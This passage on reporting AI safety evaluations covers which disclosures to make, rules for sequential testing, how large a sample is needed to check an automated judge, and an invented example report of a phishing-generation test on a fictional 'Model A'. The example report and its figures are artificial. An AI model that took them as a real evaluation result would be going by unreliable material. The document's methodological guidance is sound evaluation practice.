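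*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), says that evaluators should at least disclose the purpose, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest, and that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. It also advises withholding material that could help attackers or end up in training data. For example, a report on phishing can describe how the evaluator collected the prompts without printing them.

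For a sequential verdict, the report also has to give the stopping and deferral rules, the date when the evaluator fixed them, and the error rates calculated for the whole procedure. It should list every earlier attempt, extension, restart, tested version and tested behaviour, so that readers can tell whether the model was cleared on its first attempt or its fifth. The interval should remain valid when the results determine the sample size. If it doesn't, the evaluator should disclose this in the report.

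The check on the judge also needs a large enough sample. If people reread 50 answers that the judge marked as safe and find no mistakes, up to 5.8% of such answers could still be missed failures, at 95% confidence, which is too many to support a verdict about a 5% failure rate. In a test this short, people can read every answer.

The following invented report covers a run that reached its first cap without a verdict.

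| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model writes a phishing message in fewer than 5% of requests like those in the named prompt collection |
| Model | Model A, fixed version 2.1, through the provider's API; temperature 1.0; no system prompt; tested 3–4 September 2026 |
| Trial | One answer in a new conversation, with a new prompt drawn at random each time |
| Scoring | Fixed judge version; people read all answers and agreed with every label |
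| Plan, filed 1 September | *p*₀ = 1%, *p*₁ = 5%, both error limits 5%; boundaries ±2.944; defer at trial 112; one extension to trial 181 allowed |
| Calculated performance, including the extension | Clears 84% of 1% models and 4.3% of 5% models; flags fewer than 3% of 1% models; defers 13% of 1% models |
| Course of the test | Failures at trials 30 and 90; deferred at trial 112; extended with the same score; boundary for clearing crossed at trial 152 |
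| Verdict | Clear |
| Estimate | 2 failures in 152 trials, or 1.3%; 95% confidence sequence from 0.04% to 7.9% |
| Missing results and alarms | No undefined outcomes; no drift alarm |
| Other tests | No earlier attempts; no other behaviours or versions tested |
| Limits of the claim | Does not cover longer conversations, other prompts or later versions |
| Interests | The developer paid for the test |

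The interval extends above 5% even though the test cleared the model, because a confidence sequence for all possible rates needs more evidence to rule out 5% than Wald's test does. A reader who wants the whole interval below 5% will need more trials.
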